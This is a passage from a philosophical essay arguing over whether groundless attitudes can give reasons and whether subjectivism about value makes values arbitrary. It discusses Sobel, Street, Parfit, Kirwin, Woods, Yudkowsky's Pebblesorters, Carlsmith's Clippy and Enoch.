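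Other conditions help give people reasons without being supported by reasons themselves. A woman's signature on a contract binds her partly because she is over eighteen. She has no reason to be over eighteen, but it would be absurd to conclude that she has no reason to keep to the contract.

The obvious reply is that ages and attitudes differ in kind. It makes no sense to ask someone for her reasons for being over eighteen, but people do give reasons for what they want. In this respect, desires resemble beliefs. Suppose a man believes, for no reason, that a certain horse will win this afternoon. He has no good reason to bet on it, and any further beliefs he forms about what he will do with the winnings are just as groundless. If an unsupported belief can't support anything else, it is unclear why an unsupported desire could.

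The comparison works only if desires, like beliefs, serve as guides to something. The man at the races relies on his belief as a guide to what will happen, and a groundless belief is a poor guide. Ronnie doesn't rely on his love of dancing as a guide to anything. If realism is true, perhaps he should, since his love would then be a response to the value of dancing and could be mistaken. But an argument against subjectivism can't start by assuming realism.

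For similar reasons, Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, advises subjectivists to ground value in attitudes that can't be true or false, like wanting and liking, rather than in beliefs about what is valuable. He isn't tempted to think that things are valuable because people think they are. This restriction is sensible. The backing requirement is plausible for the belief that an activity is worthwhile, because someone who believes this without grounds has no grounds for acting as if it were true. It doesn't follow that the requirement applies to enjoying the activity.

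Julia Markovits makes a related complaint in *Moral Reason* (2014). A woman might value eating pomegranates and playing Parcheesi (a board game), and think it a brute fact about each that valuing it gives her a reason to pursue it. Markovits finds something "arbitrary and dogmatic" in valuing many unrelated ends with no deeper explanation of why they matter. In *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, Sobel (2016) replies that a collection of ends can be untidy without being inconsistent. He adds that the woman can offer a general explanation, that whatever she would value after deliberating well gives her a reason. This principle covers both pomegranates and Parcheesi, and it gives other people reasons to pursue what *they* value.

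Sobel's principle explains why a person's ends give her reasons, but it doesn't justify her in having those ends. Markovits wants more, and thinks that a person's ends matter because the person matters. A subjectivist can admit that she offers nothing of that kind, but Sobel denies that anyone contradicts herself by doing without it.

### Flannel pyjamas

Sobel thinks the best case for subjectivism comes from matters of mere taste, such as the choice of a whisky. If a woman prefers flannel pyjamas to cotton ones, and knows exactly what both are like, her preference seems to be what gives her a reason to choose flannel. Her sister, who likes cotton better, isn't making a mistake.

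Sobel defends a limited principle, the Minimal Resonance Constraint, about cases where people choose something because it pleases them, as they do with clothes, music and food. Under this principle, an option benefits them only if they would favour or like it, at least if they were rational and aware of what it was like. Peter Railton had made a similar claim about everything that is intrinsically valuable for a person. Sobel thinks Railton was right but recognizes that many philosophers would not grant so much at the start of an argument.

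Even the limited principle is a problem for the backing requirement, which applies to every attitude. If a groundless preference for flannel gives just one person a reason to buy flannel, the requirement is false. This wouldn't establish subjectivism, because the hybrid realist also accepts such reasons.

According to Sobel, philosophers who reject the principle usually do so because of examples that have nothing to do with taste. Parfit imagined someone who doesn't care about his own future agony, even after thinking it through, and John Rawls imagined a man whose main aim in life is to count blades of grass. The first man seems to have a reason to avoid the agony anyway, and the second seems to be wasting his time. Critics infer that if attitudes don't determine our reasons in these cases, they don't in any. Sobel objects that this inference works against a subjectivist who says that all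 reasons come from attitudes, but not against someone who says this only about reasons in matters of taste.

Full subjectivists do have to answer the examples. Sobel replies to Parfit that the man will mind the agony when it comes, and proposes that deliberating well includes caring now about what one will care about later. This rule doesn't assume that agony is bad or that anything else is good, so he thinks a subjectivist is entitled to it. Sobel also points out that the grass counter knows vividly what friendship and interesting work would be like, and never regrets his choice. Given these details, Sobel finds it less clear that the man would be better off at a cocktail party. Shemmer notes that Rawls himself saw nothing irrational in such a plan. People's reactions to the case differ too much for it to establish that groundless attitudes never give reasons. Even a realist who finds the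 grass counter's life pointless could consistently accept that the woman's groundless attitude about her pyjamas gives her a reason.

### What enjoyment explains

Realists who accept the backing requirement need a different account of taste. Parfit held, as a realist can about the jazz lover, that the reason comes from pleasure. He added that going without what one wants may be distressing or distracting, which is also a reason to get it. He could therefore agree that people usually have some reason to get what they want, while denying that any reason comes from the desire itself.

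Cases in which wanting and enjoyment don't occur together support this explanation. In *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, Chang borrows Scanlon's example of someone who enjoys exercise even though others have to drag him to the gym. He seems to have a reason to go even when he doesn't want to. Conversely, a smoker may crave a cigarette that she won't enjoy at all. It is hard to see what reason she has to smoke it, other than to relieve the craving.

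Sobel can accept both verdicts. On his view, the attitudes that count are accurately informed about their objects, including what it would be like to have those objects. The reluctant gym-goer would presumably favour the exercise if he kept in mind how it feels, and the smoker might lose interest in the cigarette if she appreciated how little she would like it. Sobel can also count liking among the attitudes that ground value, so that liking an experience gives a person a reason even if they didn't want it beforehand. In *Pain for Objectivists*, he complained that philosophers who reject all desire-based reasons hadn't yet given a convincing account of taste. Appealing to pleasure answers him only if they can explain pleasure without relying on the person's attitude again.

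It is hard to say whether an attitude held for no reason can give reasons. Smithies and Weiss describe a massage that is pleasant at first but becomes unpleasant when it goes on too long. They suggest that someone may feel positively and then negatively about the same sensation. If a sensation is pleasant because the person likes it, her liking it helps explain why she has a reason to seek it. Yet she may have no reason to like it, just as some people like having their shoulders rubbed for no reason.

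A realist could say instead that pleasure is a distinctive feeling which is good in itself, and that people like it because it is good. But then it should be possible to taste chocolate, have the feeling and not care for it at all. Someone in that position wouldn't seem to have any reason of taste to take another spoonful, which Sobel's constraint would explain.

Alternatively, the realist can admit that liking is part of what pleasure is, but insist that pleasure is independently valuable. On this view, a woman who likes chocolate is in a good state when she eats it, and her liking is part of that state without being what makes it good. This position is coherent, but it gives up the claim that an attitude held for no reason can't help to give anyone a reason, because her groundless liking now helps explain why she has one. The realist can still make the narrower claim that such an attitude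 can help only where something else is valuable independently of all attitudes. But subjectivists deny this claim, so it can't serve as a premise against them without a separate argument for it.

### Learning to like whisky

Kirwin offers realists a way to avoid this concession by rejecting the assumption that nothing justifies preferring one flavour to another. Her favourite ice cream is peanut-butter-cup, and she thinks it is genuinely good. On her view, liking it is a way of appreciating a value it already had, so there is a reason for liking it.

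Most realists, including Thomas Nagel, have thought this absurd, because people's tastes differ and nobody need be wrong. Kirwin explains the differences by what she calls value-expertise, an ability to notice and appreciate a particular kind of value. She compares it to the ordinary expertise of visitors to a professor's study. A janitor notices a banana skin among the waste paper, a botanist notices a rare orchid on the windowsill, and a detective notices that someone has cleaned the room suspiciously well. All these things are really there, and nobody need be mistaken. In the same way, one person may be good at appreciating peanut-butter-cup and another at appreciating vanilla. Both flavours are good, in different ways, and Kirwin doubts that there is always an answer to which is better.

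Someone who dislikes ice cream altogether is missing something, but Kirwin compares her to a colour-blind person, who isn't wrong about colours merely because she can't see them. Blaming someone for disliking ice cream, or saying that she ought to like it, would be out of place.

The account also explains what it can feel like to acquire a taste. All whiskies used to taste like paint stripper to Kirwin. With practice she began to tell the smoky ones from the smooth ones, and she seemed to be finding out what people had seen in whisky all along. Tastes can fade in the same way. She used to go alone to see difficult European films, and now prefers to watch crime dramas. She thinks this is partly because she has lost patience and stamina, leaving her less able to appreciate something good.

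If Kirwin is right, the contingency of people's tastes does not undermine them. A woman may appreciate classical music because she heard a lot of it as a child, or because her hearing happens to be unusually acute. Her appreciation is still an ability to hear what is good in the music, even though accidents explain how she came to have it.

However, some people find coriander disgusting, which is different from being unable to appreciate it. To them the leaves taste of soap. They have a positive reason to avoid coriander, whereas a colour-blind visitor to a gallery has no comparable reason to avoid red paintings. Kirwin could say that the soapy taste is bad in itself, or that having an unpleasant experience is. If the taste is bad in itself, the same leaves offer some people a genuine good and others a genuine evil. That is possible, but it is hard to see what makes the taste bad except that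 these people can't stand it. If the experience is bad in itself, she faces the earlier question about what makes an experience unpleasant.

Comparisons raise a further difficulty. An expert taster might appreciate everything there is to appreciate in both chocolate and vanilla and still like chocolate more. She has a reason to order chocolate, but on Kirwin's account neither flavour has to be better than the other, and she isn't missing anything in the vanilla. The natural explanation is that liking chocolate more gives her the reason. Kirwin might answer that the taster gets more of the available value from chocolate, but would then have to explain what that means, if not that the taster enjoys it more.

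Kirwin aims to show that idiosyncratic tastes are compatible with realism, and she says that nothing in her account would persuade anyone who wasn't already a realist. A realist who accepts her account can keep the backing requirement, but can't use the account as evidence for it. The dispute therefore depends on whether there is any other reason to accept the requirement. Quinn's example doesn't provide one, because Radioman has no liking for what he does. Nor does the comparison with groundless beliefs, because it assumes that desires, like beliefs, can be correct or incorrect.

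## Does it matter that the agent could have been made differently?

If an attitude can give reasons without having any support of its own, it is hard to see why only harmless attitudes should do so. A woman's groundless liking for flannel gives her a reason to buy flannel pyjamas. If someone else has a groundless liking for other people's pain, subjectivism seems to imply that this person has a reason to hurt them. Realists can therefore drop the claim that basic attitudes need support and object to this implication instead. They describe agents with appalling or ridiculous values and say that those agents are plainly mistaken. They also ask what would have been good if we had turned out like them.

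### Ideally coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street, a subjectivist, calls such imagined agents ideally coherent eccentrics. They have repugnant or bizarre values, but they know all the facts and are perfectly consistent. The best known is Allan Gibbard's version of the emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. Gibbard stipulates that Caligula keeps this aim however much he learns and reflects, although some subjectivists hope that no agent could.

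Street accepts that Caligula has reasons to torture people. Her view, Humean constructivism, is that an agent's reasons are whatever follows from that agent's own evaluative standpoint, and that no substantive values are common to all standpoints. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes her definition, on which something is a reason for an agent if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgements about reasons. This definition doesn't limit what the judgements can favour. If Caligula judges that a victim's scream is a reason to continue the torture, and none of his other judgements conflicts with this, then it is a reason for him. Guardo notes that Caligula's reasons to torture could even be conclusive.

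This looks like a refutation to many philosophers. Street replied in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* that they haven't imagined Caligula in enough detail. Someone who hears about a man who loves torture tends to assume that he is otherwise like people she knows. She may suppose that he has friends, resents unfairness to himself and wants to be admired. Such a man has many attitudes that conflict with his cruelty, so a subjectivist can agree that he is making a mistake. Gibbard's Caligula has none of these attitudes, or has them only in forms that fit with torture. He is more like a member of another species than a wicked man, and Street thinks that once we imagine him fully, it is much less clear that he has overlooked a reason.

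Woods (2018), in *Footing the Cost (of Normative Subjectivism)*, supports her with Wittgenstein's example of imaginary people who sell wood by the area of ground it covers, however high the pile. Barry Stroud argued that they seem irrational because we picture them keeping all our other measuring practices, which would clash with this one. To judge them fairly, we would have to understand things like how they build houses and what they do with money, which nobody has worked out.

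Street also warns that readers can easily take "reason" to mean "moral reason". She and the realist agree that morality forbids torture whoever does it. They disagree only about whether every agent has reason, all things considered, to do what morality requires. Philippa Foot made a similar point about etiquette. The rule that people should respect their elders applies even to those who don't want to be polite, but few philosophers conclude that everyone must have a reason to follow such rules.

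Street's argument shows that our reaction to Caligula may not be good evidence that he is mistaken, since we may be picturing an ordinary human being instead of the Caligula described. However, not everyone's reaction depends on a picture of his psychology. A realist may be thinking about the person he is torturing. She believes that this person's agony is a reason for anyone to stop, and hearing more about how consistent Caligula's attitudes are will not change her mind, because she never thought he was inconsistent. She can't use this belief as a premise against someone who denies it, but she didn't arrive at it by failing to imagine Caligula properly.

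### Pain on a Tuesday

Parfit's case of Future Tuesday Indifference avoids some of this trouble, because the man in it is mostly like us and harms only himself. He cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except when they will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anybody would. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, such as that the pain will hurt less or happen to someone else. Parfit thought the man's preference was clearly irrational.

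Street asks what this man would be like. If his attitude changes at midnight, he works against himself. From Wednesday to Monday he books the operation and prevents himself from cancelling it, and on Tuesday he tries to escape from the clinic. It is almost as though another agent took over his body once a week. If his attitude stays the same on Tuesdays, so that he is indifferent to the pain even while he feels it, he looks more like a monk who can hold a hot coal without distress. Street describes a character called Indy who is built this way, perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history. Indy becomes detached from pain every seventh day and plans accordingly, so his choice of Tuesday for the operation seems quite sensible.

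Richard Chappell objects, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), that Indy isn't the man Parfit had in mind. Indy's detachment doesn't depend on his knowing what day it is. Locked in a dungeon where he couldn't count the days, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. So the experience itself differs on Tuesdays, and Indy may just prefer to have his pains when they won't make him suffer. That is a normal preference, and we can't learn anything from it about someone who cares which day it is.

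Chappell proposes a man whose psychology is uniform through the week and whose preferences refer to Tuesday as such. If he wrongly believes that it is Wednesday, a Tuesday pain hurts him as much as any other. We then offer him a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. He can have intense suffering on Tuesday, while the machine makes him believe that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering. If Indy does the same, he no longer seems reasonable. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he wasn't indifferent to Tuesday suffering.

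The objection restores the case, but it doesn't follow that only a realist can explain what is wrong with the man's choice. He will hate what happens to him in the machine, so his attitude now conflicts with the one he will have then. On Sobel's rule that one should care now about one's later concerns, he would be making a mistake. Street can't say this so easily, because on her definition his reasons depend on how his judgements look from his own standpoint. If that standpoint discounts what he feels on Tuesdays, nothing in it requires him to give his future distress any weight.

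### The agony argument

Parfit's man who doesn't care about his own future agony, even after ideal deliberation, has no odd attitude to the calendar. In *On What Matters*, Parfit adds that the agony won't stop the man from getting anything else that he wants, and argues as follows:

1. If subjectivism is true, someone in this position has no reason to want to avoid the agony.
2. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony.
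3. So subjectivism is false.

The subjectivist can't appeal to Indy's detachment, because a sensation that someone doesn't mind isn't agony. Real people are almost never like this, but that doesn't answer Parfit's point that an agent's reason to avoid agony shouldn't depend on whether it happens to be the kind of creature that cares.

Sobel's rule would block the first premise, but Parfit thought that subjectivists weren't entitled to such rules. He thought they could require an agent to deliberate in a certain way, such as by imagining the facts vividly and avoiding inconsistency, but that if they required the agent to end up caring about future agony, they would be admitting that there is a reason to care about it. Sobel can answer that his rule applies just as well to someone who will enjoy olives next year and can't stand them now.

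Yet the subjectivist still needs to explain why the rule applies to an agent who doesn't care about his later attitudes. A natural answer is that an agent's reasons come from the attitudes he has over his whole life, and his present ones have no special weight. But then a student who despises snobs, and who expects to be one at fifty, already has some reason to start befriending people of high status. If she rejects that, she needs some explanation of why her later distaste for pain counts now when her later distaste for certain accents doesn't.

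A subjectivist may instead question the second premise. It is as plausible as any premise in ethics when "everyone" means the people we know, all of whom dislike agony and nearly all of whom care about it in advance, but whether it holds for every possible agent is the point in dispute. Yet the premise seems no weaker when applied to Parfit's imaginary man, since he will be in agony and it will be as bad for him as it would be for us. The argument therefore counts heavily against theories that appeal only to what an agent would now want. A theory that appeals to the agent's attitudes at all times can escape it, if its defenders can accept what the theory implies about the snob.

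### If we had valued cruelty

So far, the agents with unusual values have been other people, but we could have had unusual values too. If our valuing something makes it good, as subjectivists claim, then it seems that cruelty would have been good if we had valued it. Most people think this is false. If we had valued cruelty, we would have been horrible, and cruelty would have been as bad as it is now.

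Subjectivists can agree with them through rigidification, which ties a word's meaning to how things actually are. Suppose a woman invents the name "kitchen yellow" for the colour of her kitchen walls. If she had painted the walls blue, kitchen yellow would still have been a shade of yellow. Her walls gave the word its meaning, but she can use it to describe situations in which the walls are different. In the same way, a subjectivist can say that "good" refers to what we value as we actually are. When we imagine a world where people admire cruelty, we use the word with its actual meaning and find that cruelty there is bad.

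Woods makes a closely related distinction more exact. He starts with a context, which is a pair ⟨c, n⟩. Here c is a circumstance, meaning a set of facts that aren't about reasons or value, and n is a system of norms. Each circumstance also gives rise to norms of its own, n_c. On the theory that he uses as his example, conventionalism, these are the conventions of the people in c, and they settle what reasons those people have. A claim R about someone's reasons can then hold universally in either of two senses:

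- R is *evaluatively* universal at ⟨c, n⟩ if it holds at ⟨c′, n⟩ for every circumstance c′.
- R is *ontically* universal at ⟨c, n⟩ if it holds at ⟨c′, n_c′⟩ for every circumstance c′.

A claim is evaluatively universal if it holds when we judge every imagined society by our own norms, and ontically universal if it holds when we judge each society by its own norms. "No one ever has a reason to be cruel merely for fun" seems to be evaluatively universal, because our norms condemn such cruelty everywhere, even where it is popular. Subjectivists have to deny only that the claim is ontically universal. As Lenman has pointed out, a person may hold that killing would be wrong even if he stopped disapproving of it, and this view is still part of his moral outlook.

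In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis held that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He saw that this makes it contingent what is valuable, and that rigidifying the definition would remove the unwelcome counterfactual. But he thought this would make the worry harder to express without getting rid of it. If the woman with the yellow kitchen invents a name for the colour, her choice of yellow is no less an accident. People who loved cruelty would have stood in the same relation to cruelty as we do to kindness, and they would have had a word for it that worked as "good" works for us.

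Lewis seems right about this. Rigidification answers the charge, which opponents often make, that subjectivists must approve of cruelty in the imagined world. It doesn't answer someone who already understands that subjectivists disapprove of it and wants to know whether anything besides our own make-up favours our side. Lewis didn't find the remaining contingency disastrous. If a value must by definition be a value necessarily, then strictly speaking there are no values, but he thought that the things we are disposed to value deserve the name well enough. He also thought that how upset to be about the contingency is largely a matter of temperament.

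Woods tries to weaken the ontic version as well. He asks what it would take for a society whose members have no false beliefs about animals to have norms that permit kicking dogs. We disapprove of it because it hurts dogs, and because we live closely with them and feel for them. In the nearest world where people approve, perhaps dogs enjoy being kicked, and then it isn't obvious that kicking them is bad. If instead the people there have no sympathy for animals but are otherwise like us, their attitudes will clash badly. And if we change the rest of their psychology to fit, Woods says he can't imagine what they would be like, and guesses his readers can't either. He concludes that our intuitions about such people are no evidence.

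That may be too quick. In many periods, crowds have gone to see animals tormented for entertainment, and we have some idea of what they enjoyed. More importantly, conventionalism implies that if a society's conventions direct people to be cruel, they have an ontic reason to be cruel. A critic can find this implication incredible without being able to imagine how those people feel.

### Sorting pebbles

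Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gave an unusually forthright defence of our own values in 2008. He imagined a species, the Pebblesorters, who care only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. A heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles, so they approve of a heap of 19 and are appalled by a heap of 38. They find music and jokes pointless, since neither helps to sort pebbles.

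Yudkowsky denies that the Pebblesorters disagree with us about anything. Their word for what to do, which he writes as "p-right", refers to whatever leads to prime-numbered heaps, while our word "right" refers to a complicated set of things that includes happiness, mercy and laughter. Both species can agree that sorting a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19 is p-right, and that it isn't right. Yudkowsky calls something arbitrary when we expect a justification for it and find none. Pebblesorting is arbitrary by that test, but saving a child from a fire isn't, because we can explain at length why it matters. He says he adopts the human perspective because it is right, not because it is human. He therefore rejects the label of relativist and holds that we really are better than the Pebblesorters.

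This is rigidification again, but Yudkowsky improves on it by applying it to the choice between perspectives. He is surely correct that a person deciding whether to save a child should think about the child, and that learning about the Pebblesorters gives her no reason to start sorting pebbles. The fact that other minds call other things right does not imply that it makes no difference which things we do.

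The main objection is that a Pebblesorter could give the same defence with the words exchanged. She could say that she chooses heaps because they are p-right, not because she is a Pebblesorter, and that her species is p-better than ours. If Yudkowsky's statements are true, so are hers. Carlsmith makes the same point about Clippy. We can make "good", as we use it, refer to love and joy, so that "clipping is good" is false when we assess it, but whatever we can say about ourselves has a counterpart that is true of Clippy. Yudkowsky grants the symmetry but thinks it doesn't matter, because "p-better" isn't a kind of better. The objector thinks it matters a great deal, because she wanted to know whether our side has an advantage that the other side couldn't claim in its own terms.

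On Yudkowsky's account, the advantage the objector asks for doesn't exist. Whether that should bother anyone depends on whether their confidence in their values relied on it. The account also has a problem with differences among humans. It gives "right" a single meaning for all humans, but it is doubtful that every human would value the same things even after long reflection. If two people's values differ deeply enough, they will mean different things by "right", and their argument about capital punishment or eating meat may involve no more disagreement than Yudkowsky finds between us and the Pebblesorters.

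### Living with contingency

Some subjectivists respond by accepting that our values are contingent and asking what we have lost. Street does this in *Coming to Terms with Contingency*. A person can question any of her values in light of the others, and may end up changing many of them. But if she questions them all at once, asking whether she should have this whole set instead of Caligula's, she is like the onlooker who has set every concern aside. Street thinks this question has no answer, much as there is no answer to whether a rope is too long until we know what it is for. So being unable to answer it doesn't mean she lacks a justification she ought to have.

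This observation won't persuade a realist, but it is useful to the people Street is replying to, who have already accepted subjectivism and feel that their values have lost their foundation. They were looking for a standard outside their own standpoint, but their theory implies that there never was one, so they haven't lost it.

Julia Driver argues more directly that contingency doesn't bring a vicious kind of arbitrariness. She thinks a Humean can find reasons that apply to all social beings, whatever else they care about. On her view, evaluating is part of a social being's practical point of view, and certain reasons for action follow from it. If she is right, these reasons are contingent, because there might have been no social beings, but no social being would lose them by liking different things. Clippy, if it lives alone, would not have them. Driver's proposal is thus more modest than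 Kantian attempts to bind every agent. It still needs a convincing account of how evaluating others commits anyone to treating them decently, since a Caligula could constantly evaluate his victims by how well they scream.

Woods examines whether people could still use judgements about reasons in the ordinary way if they believed them to be contingent. He quotes Smith's remark that if reasons were relative, "mere reflection on that fact would suffice to undermine their normative significance." This resembles Smith's argument against desires that a person merely happened to start with, and Woods thinks experience counts against it. People know that others differ in how much risk they will accept and in what they want from life, yet they go on planning their own lives as before. Most of us feel that foreigners drive on the wrong side of the road even though we know that either side would do.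 Woods is rather indifferent to chocolate, but his friends still like it even though they know that tastes vary.

These cases show that a standard can go on guiding someone who believes it to be contingent. Smith might object that he was asking whether it *should* guide her. But she has to use some standard to answer that, and few people's standards include a rule that only universal reasons count, though some do. A nun who gave up everything because she believed God's purposes bind all rational beings wouldn't have done so for a purpose that was merely hers. If she became a subjectivist, she might lose her reasons, because they depended on a belief she no longer held. For the rest of us, Woods's reply seems adequate.

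It is harder to see how we could use contingent standards to judge other people. His distinction between evaluative and ontic reasons helps here. If a man refuses to give anything to famine relief because he doesn't care about strangers, a critic can still say that he has a reason to give, judging by her norms. She needn't change her mind when he replies that he doesn't share them. With some other standards, it would be silly to insist like this. Woods thinks it rude to show his bare feet, but this gives him no reason to keep his shoes on in a Turkish home, where the custom is to take them off. That is because our norms of etiquette tell us to follow local custom. Since our moral norms mostly don't, we apply them even to people who reject them.

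The man who refuses to give can likewise judge the critic by his own norms, so this doesn't explain why they should bother to talk. Woods answers that discussion about reasons usually starts from common ground. Two people may agree that suffering is bad, that there are reasons against taking life, and that they should make their views more coherent. One argues that these commitments count against third-trimester abortions because a fetus may suffer by then. The other may come to agree, or may try to show that something else they both accept supports the opposite conclusion. They need only suppose that they share enough to make progress, not that every possible agent would be moved by the argument.

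Sometimes people share too few concerns for one to reason with the other. Kate Manne, whom Woods quotes, describes trying to persuade a man who is nasty to his wife to treat her better. He finally says that he really doesn't care about her or about anything that kindness would achieve. Manne thinks that one can still condemn or pressure him at that point, but one is no longer reasoning with him.

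Woods is optimistic that such cases are rare. He thinks human outlooks overlap widely, and that when people do terrible things we should first look for false beliefs that explain it. This fits Street's view, quoted by Guardo, that similarities in people's reasons depend on contingent similarities in their starting points and circumstances. Foot thought such similarities were nothing to be nervous about. During the siege of Leningrad, each defender was protected from the German army only by the contingent fact that other citizens shared their devotion to the city, and this doesn't seem to have troubled them. Woods offers little evidence for the overlap beyond inviting readers to look around and talk to people. The siege is also an awkward example, because the besieging soldiers were devoted to their own side.

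### Tennis, films and dogs

David Enoch argues that subjectivism gives the wrong account of what actual people should do when they differ. Suppose two friends plan to spend an afternoon together, and one wants to play tennis while the other wants to see a film. Neither should simply insist on their own choice. They might toss a coin, or play tennis today and see the film next week. Now suppose one of them wants to spend the afternoon tormenting a dog, and the other thinks this is wrong. The friend who objects has no duty to compromise.

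In *Taking Morality Seriously*, Enoch bases his argument on a principle that he calls Impartiality. When a conflict between people is due merely to their preferences or similar attitudes, they should step back from those attitudes and look for an impartial solution, and it is wrong for either of them to stand firm. He applies it first to a crude form of subjectivism:

1. Moral judgements just report the speaker's preferences.
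2. So conflicts due to moral disagreement are conflicts of preference.
3. By Impartiality, the parties to such conflicts should step back and find an impartial solution.
4. But in many moral conflicts people may stand firm, and sometimes they must.

The first and third claims together contradict the fourth, and Enoch rejects the first. He thinks more sophisticated theories face the same problem if they make moral truth depend on our attitudes, because moral conflicts are then still fundamentally clashes of attitudes.

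The argument has the merit of using a moral principle that subjectivists are likely to accept, though perhaps not in such a general form. If a man wants a second date and the woman he took to dinner doesn't, only their preferences are at issue, yet she isn't obliged to compromise by meeting him for coffee. Enoch could say that this is more than a conflict of preferences because she has a right to choose her own company, but a subjectivist can agree about the right and then say the same about the dog.

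This suggests a better account of the tennis case. The friend who wants to play tennis thinks that the afternoon matters only because of what each of them would enjoy. Once he remembers that his friend has preferences too, his own concerns give him a reason to compromise. The friend who wants to protect the dog thinks that its pain matters whether or not she minds it. She condemns tormenting it even in hypothetical situations where she enjoys doing so. She applies this attitude with her present norms held fixed, as in rigidification, and it gives her no reason to step back. Woods similarly remarks that no sensible subjectivist can treat everybody's normative beliefs as on a par.

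Enoch may feel that this allows her to be stubborn and call it principle. The man with the stick could equally declare that his fun isn't open to negotiation. From a neutral point of view, each is standing firm on an attitude. But the demand that she take up the neutral view before she acts is itself a moral demand, and it is far less plausible than the original advice about tennis. Enoch's argument does succeed against anyone who thinks that moral convictions are *merely* preferences, like preferences about how to spend an afternoon. A subjectivist who distinguishes moral convictions from such preferences by their content, and by whether they depend on the agent's own enjoyment, can accept what he says about compromise without becoming a realist.

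### Saying "Stop"

Carlsmith presents a case that is harder to settle by drawing distinctions. Some bored men rough up a homeless man who sleeps in an alley, pushing him down when he tries to run and breaking one of his ribs. Carlsmith imagines coming upon them and saying "Stop". He would feel that he had the authority to say it, and that this authority came from something deeper than his own will or even the victim's. He thinks he would not be reporting that he dislikes what they are doing, warning them that he will fight, or telling them that they would regret it if they understood themselves better.

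Carlsmith explains what is special about this by drawing on Stephen Darwall, who uses Hobbes's distinction between counsel and command. If a man on a bus is standing on your foot, you can counsel him by pointing this out and saying that, by his own standards, it would be better if he moved. You can also command him to get off your foot, which you have every right to do. Being right about someone's mistake isn't enough to give you the authority to command them. Bob may be making a terrible mistake in refusing chemotherapy, judged by everything he cares about, but it is his decision, and a friend who ordered him to have it would usually be overstepping.

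This matters because subjectivists often try to condemn wrongdoers by showing that they are mistaken by their own standards. A subjectivist once told Carlsmith that the Nazis really wanted physical and emotional security, and that with better information and more reflection they would not have endorsed what they did. He doubts that our condemnation depends on that being true. Even if it is true of the men in the alley, we would only be advising them by pointing it out. He also notes that realists have to explain where the authority to condemn comes from. If pleasure were the one objective value, we could tell the men that they were failing to maximize it, but this wouldn't explain our right to tell them to stop.

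Carlsmith tentatively suggests that the authority comes from norms that agents with very different aims have strong reason to commit to and enforce. Agents who want paperclips and agents who want happiness can both do better if they leave each other room and don't attack the weak whenever they feel like it. Someone who says "Stop" in the name of such norms speaks for more than her own preferences. She also treats the men as members of a community who can answer for what they do, unlike a flood or a tiger. Carlsmith admits that this doesn't capture everything he feels. The men's cruelty seems to him simply wrong, something that must stop, as if God were roaring in anger, and an agreement among self-interested parties seems thin by comparison. The suggestion is also weakest where the victim has no power. Agents of many kinds have reason to make terms with those who can help or hurt them, and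 the man in the alley can do neither. To protect him, the norms would have to rest on concern for people like him, or on each agent's uncertainty about whether it might one day be in his position.

Even so, a subjectivist can tell the attackers to stop. She can also say that what they are doing is wrong, and mean it without adding "from my point of view", because her norms condemn it whatever the attackers think. If they are ordinary men who have been drinking, she can probably add that they have reasons of their own to stop, because most people care about some things that conflict with beating a stranger. And she can pull them off the victim. Her reason for doing so is his broken rib, and she doesn't need to show that the attackers share that reason.

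She can't say that they would have a reason of their own to stop, no matter what they cared about. If one of them turned out to be a coherent Caligula, who had thought everything through and still wanted only the man's pain, she would have to admit that he had made no mistake by his own standards and, on her theory, had violated no standard independent of everyone's attitudes. She could still judge him by her norms and restrain him. A realist would add that he had a reason to stop, which he was unable or unwilling to see.

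## Does realism avoid arbitrariness?

A realist thinks that even a coherent Caligula has a reason to stop torturing his victim, because the victim is in agony and agony is bad. She may be able to say a little about why agony is bad, but she will eventually reach a truth that she can't explain further. Subjectivists can therefore reply that realism faces the same arbitrariness objection. Their explanation of why paperclips are valuable relative to Clippy ends with Clippy's goal, and her explanation of Caligula's reason ends with the badness of agony. She also needs to explain why the badness of agony is normative when other facts about agony, such as its effect on the pulse, are not, and she probably can't.

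### Where explanations and justifications stop

An explanation gives the reason something is so, while a justification gives a reason why someone should do, believe or care about something. We can lack an explanation without lacking a justification we need, and the reverse is also possible. Physicists may never find out why electrons have the charge they have, and perhaps there is no answer, but nobody has done anything unjustified as a result. A man who bets on a horse for no reason does lack a justification, even if a psychologist can explain exactly why he chose it.

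Subjectivists hold that justification and explanation both stop at the agent's basic attitudes, while realists hold that facts about value can justify even those attitudes. A nurse who wants to relieve a patient's agony can justify wanting this by pointing out that agony is bad. The badness of agony may have no explanation, but it isn't an attitude, so it makes no sense to ask for the nurse's reason for it.

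Carlsmith's remark about what Clippy is made out of describes where an explanation ends. If that were the whole complaint, it would apply to realism and any other theory whose explanations come to an end. Smith's version is more dangerous to subjectivism because it concerns justification, specifically whether a consideration has authority over the agent. The realist can offer the badness of agony as a justification for the nurse's concern, while the subjectivist can only reply that wanting and liking don't need reasons behind them. But this gives the realist an advantage only if the badness of agony really does justify that concern. Being an unexplained fact isn't enough, since an unexplained fact about electrons wouldn't justify anyone in caring about electrons.

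Realists can add that their explanations end in necessary truths, like those of arithmetic. Clippy's programmers could have given it the goal of making staples instead, but most realists think that agony is necessarily bad. This would answer the charge of contingency for value itself, but necessity doesn't give these truths authority. It is also necessary that 19 is prime, and therefore that a heap of 19 pebbles is p-right in Yudkowsky's sense, but this gives us no reason to build the heap.

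A better reply is that the badness of agony is intelligible. Someone who has badly burned her hand doesn't find it mysterious that such pain is bad, whereas reading "paperclips" in a machine's slot doesn't make paperclips seem worth having. However, hating the pain is part of being in agony, and a subjectivist can say that this attitude is why the badness is so easy to understand. We also think about agony as creatures who suffer it, while we look at Clippy's goal from outside. A Pebblesorter presumably finds the correctness of 19 just as obvious. The reply also covers only some of the values realists believe in. It is much less obvious that anyone who understands what knowledge is can see why it is good, or how much of it would be worth a day's toothache.

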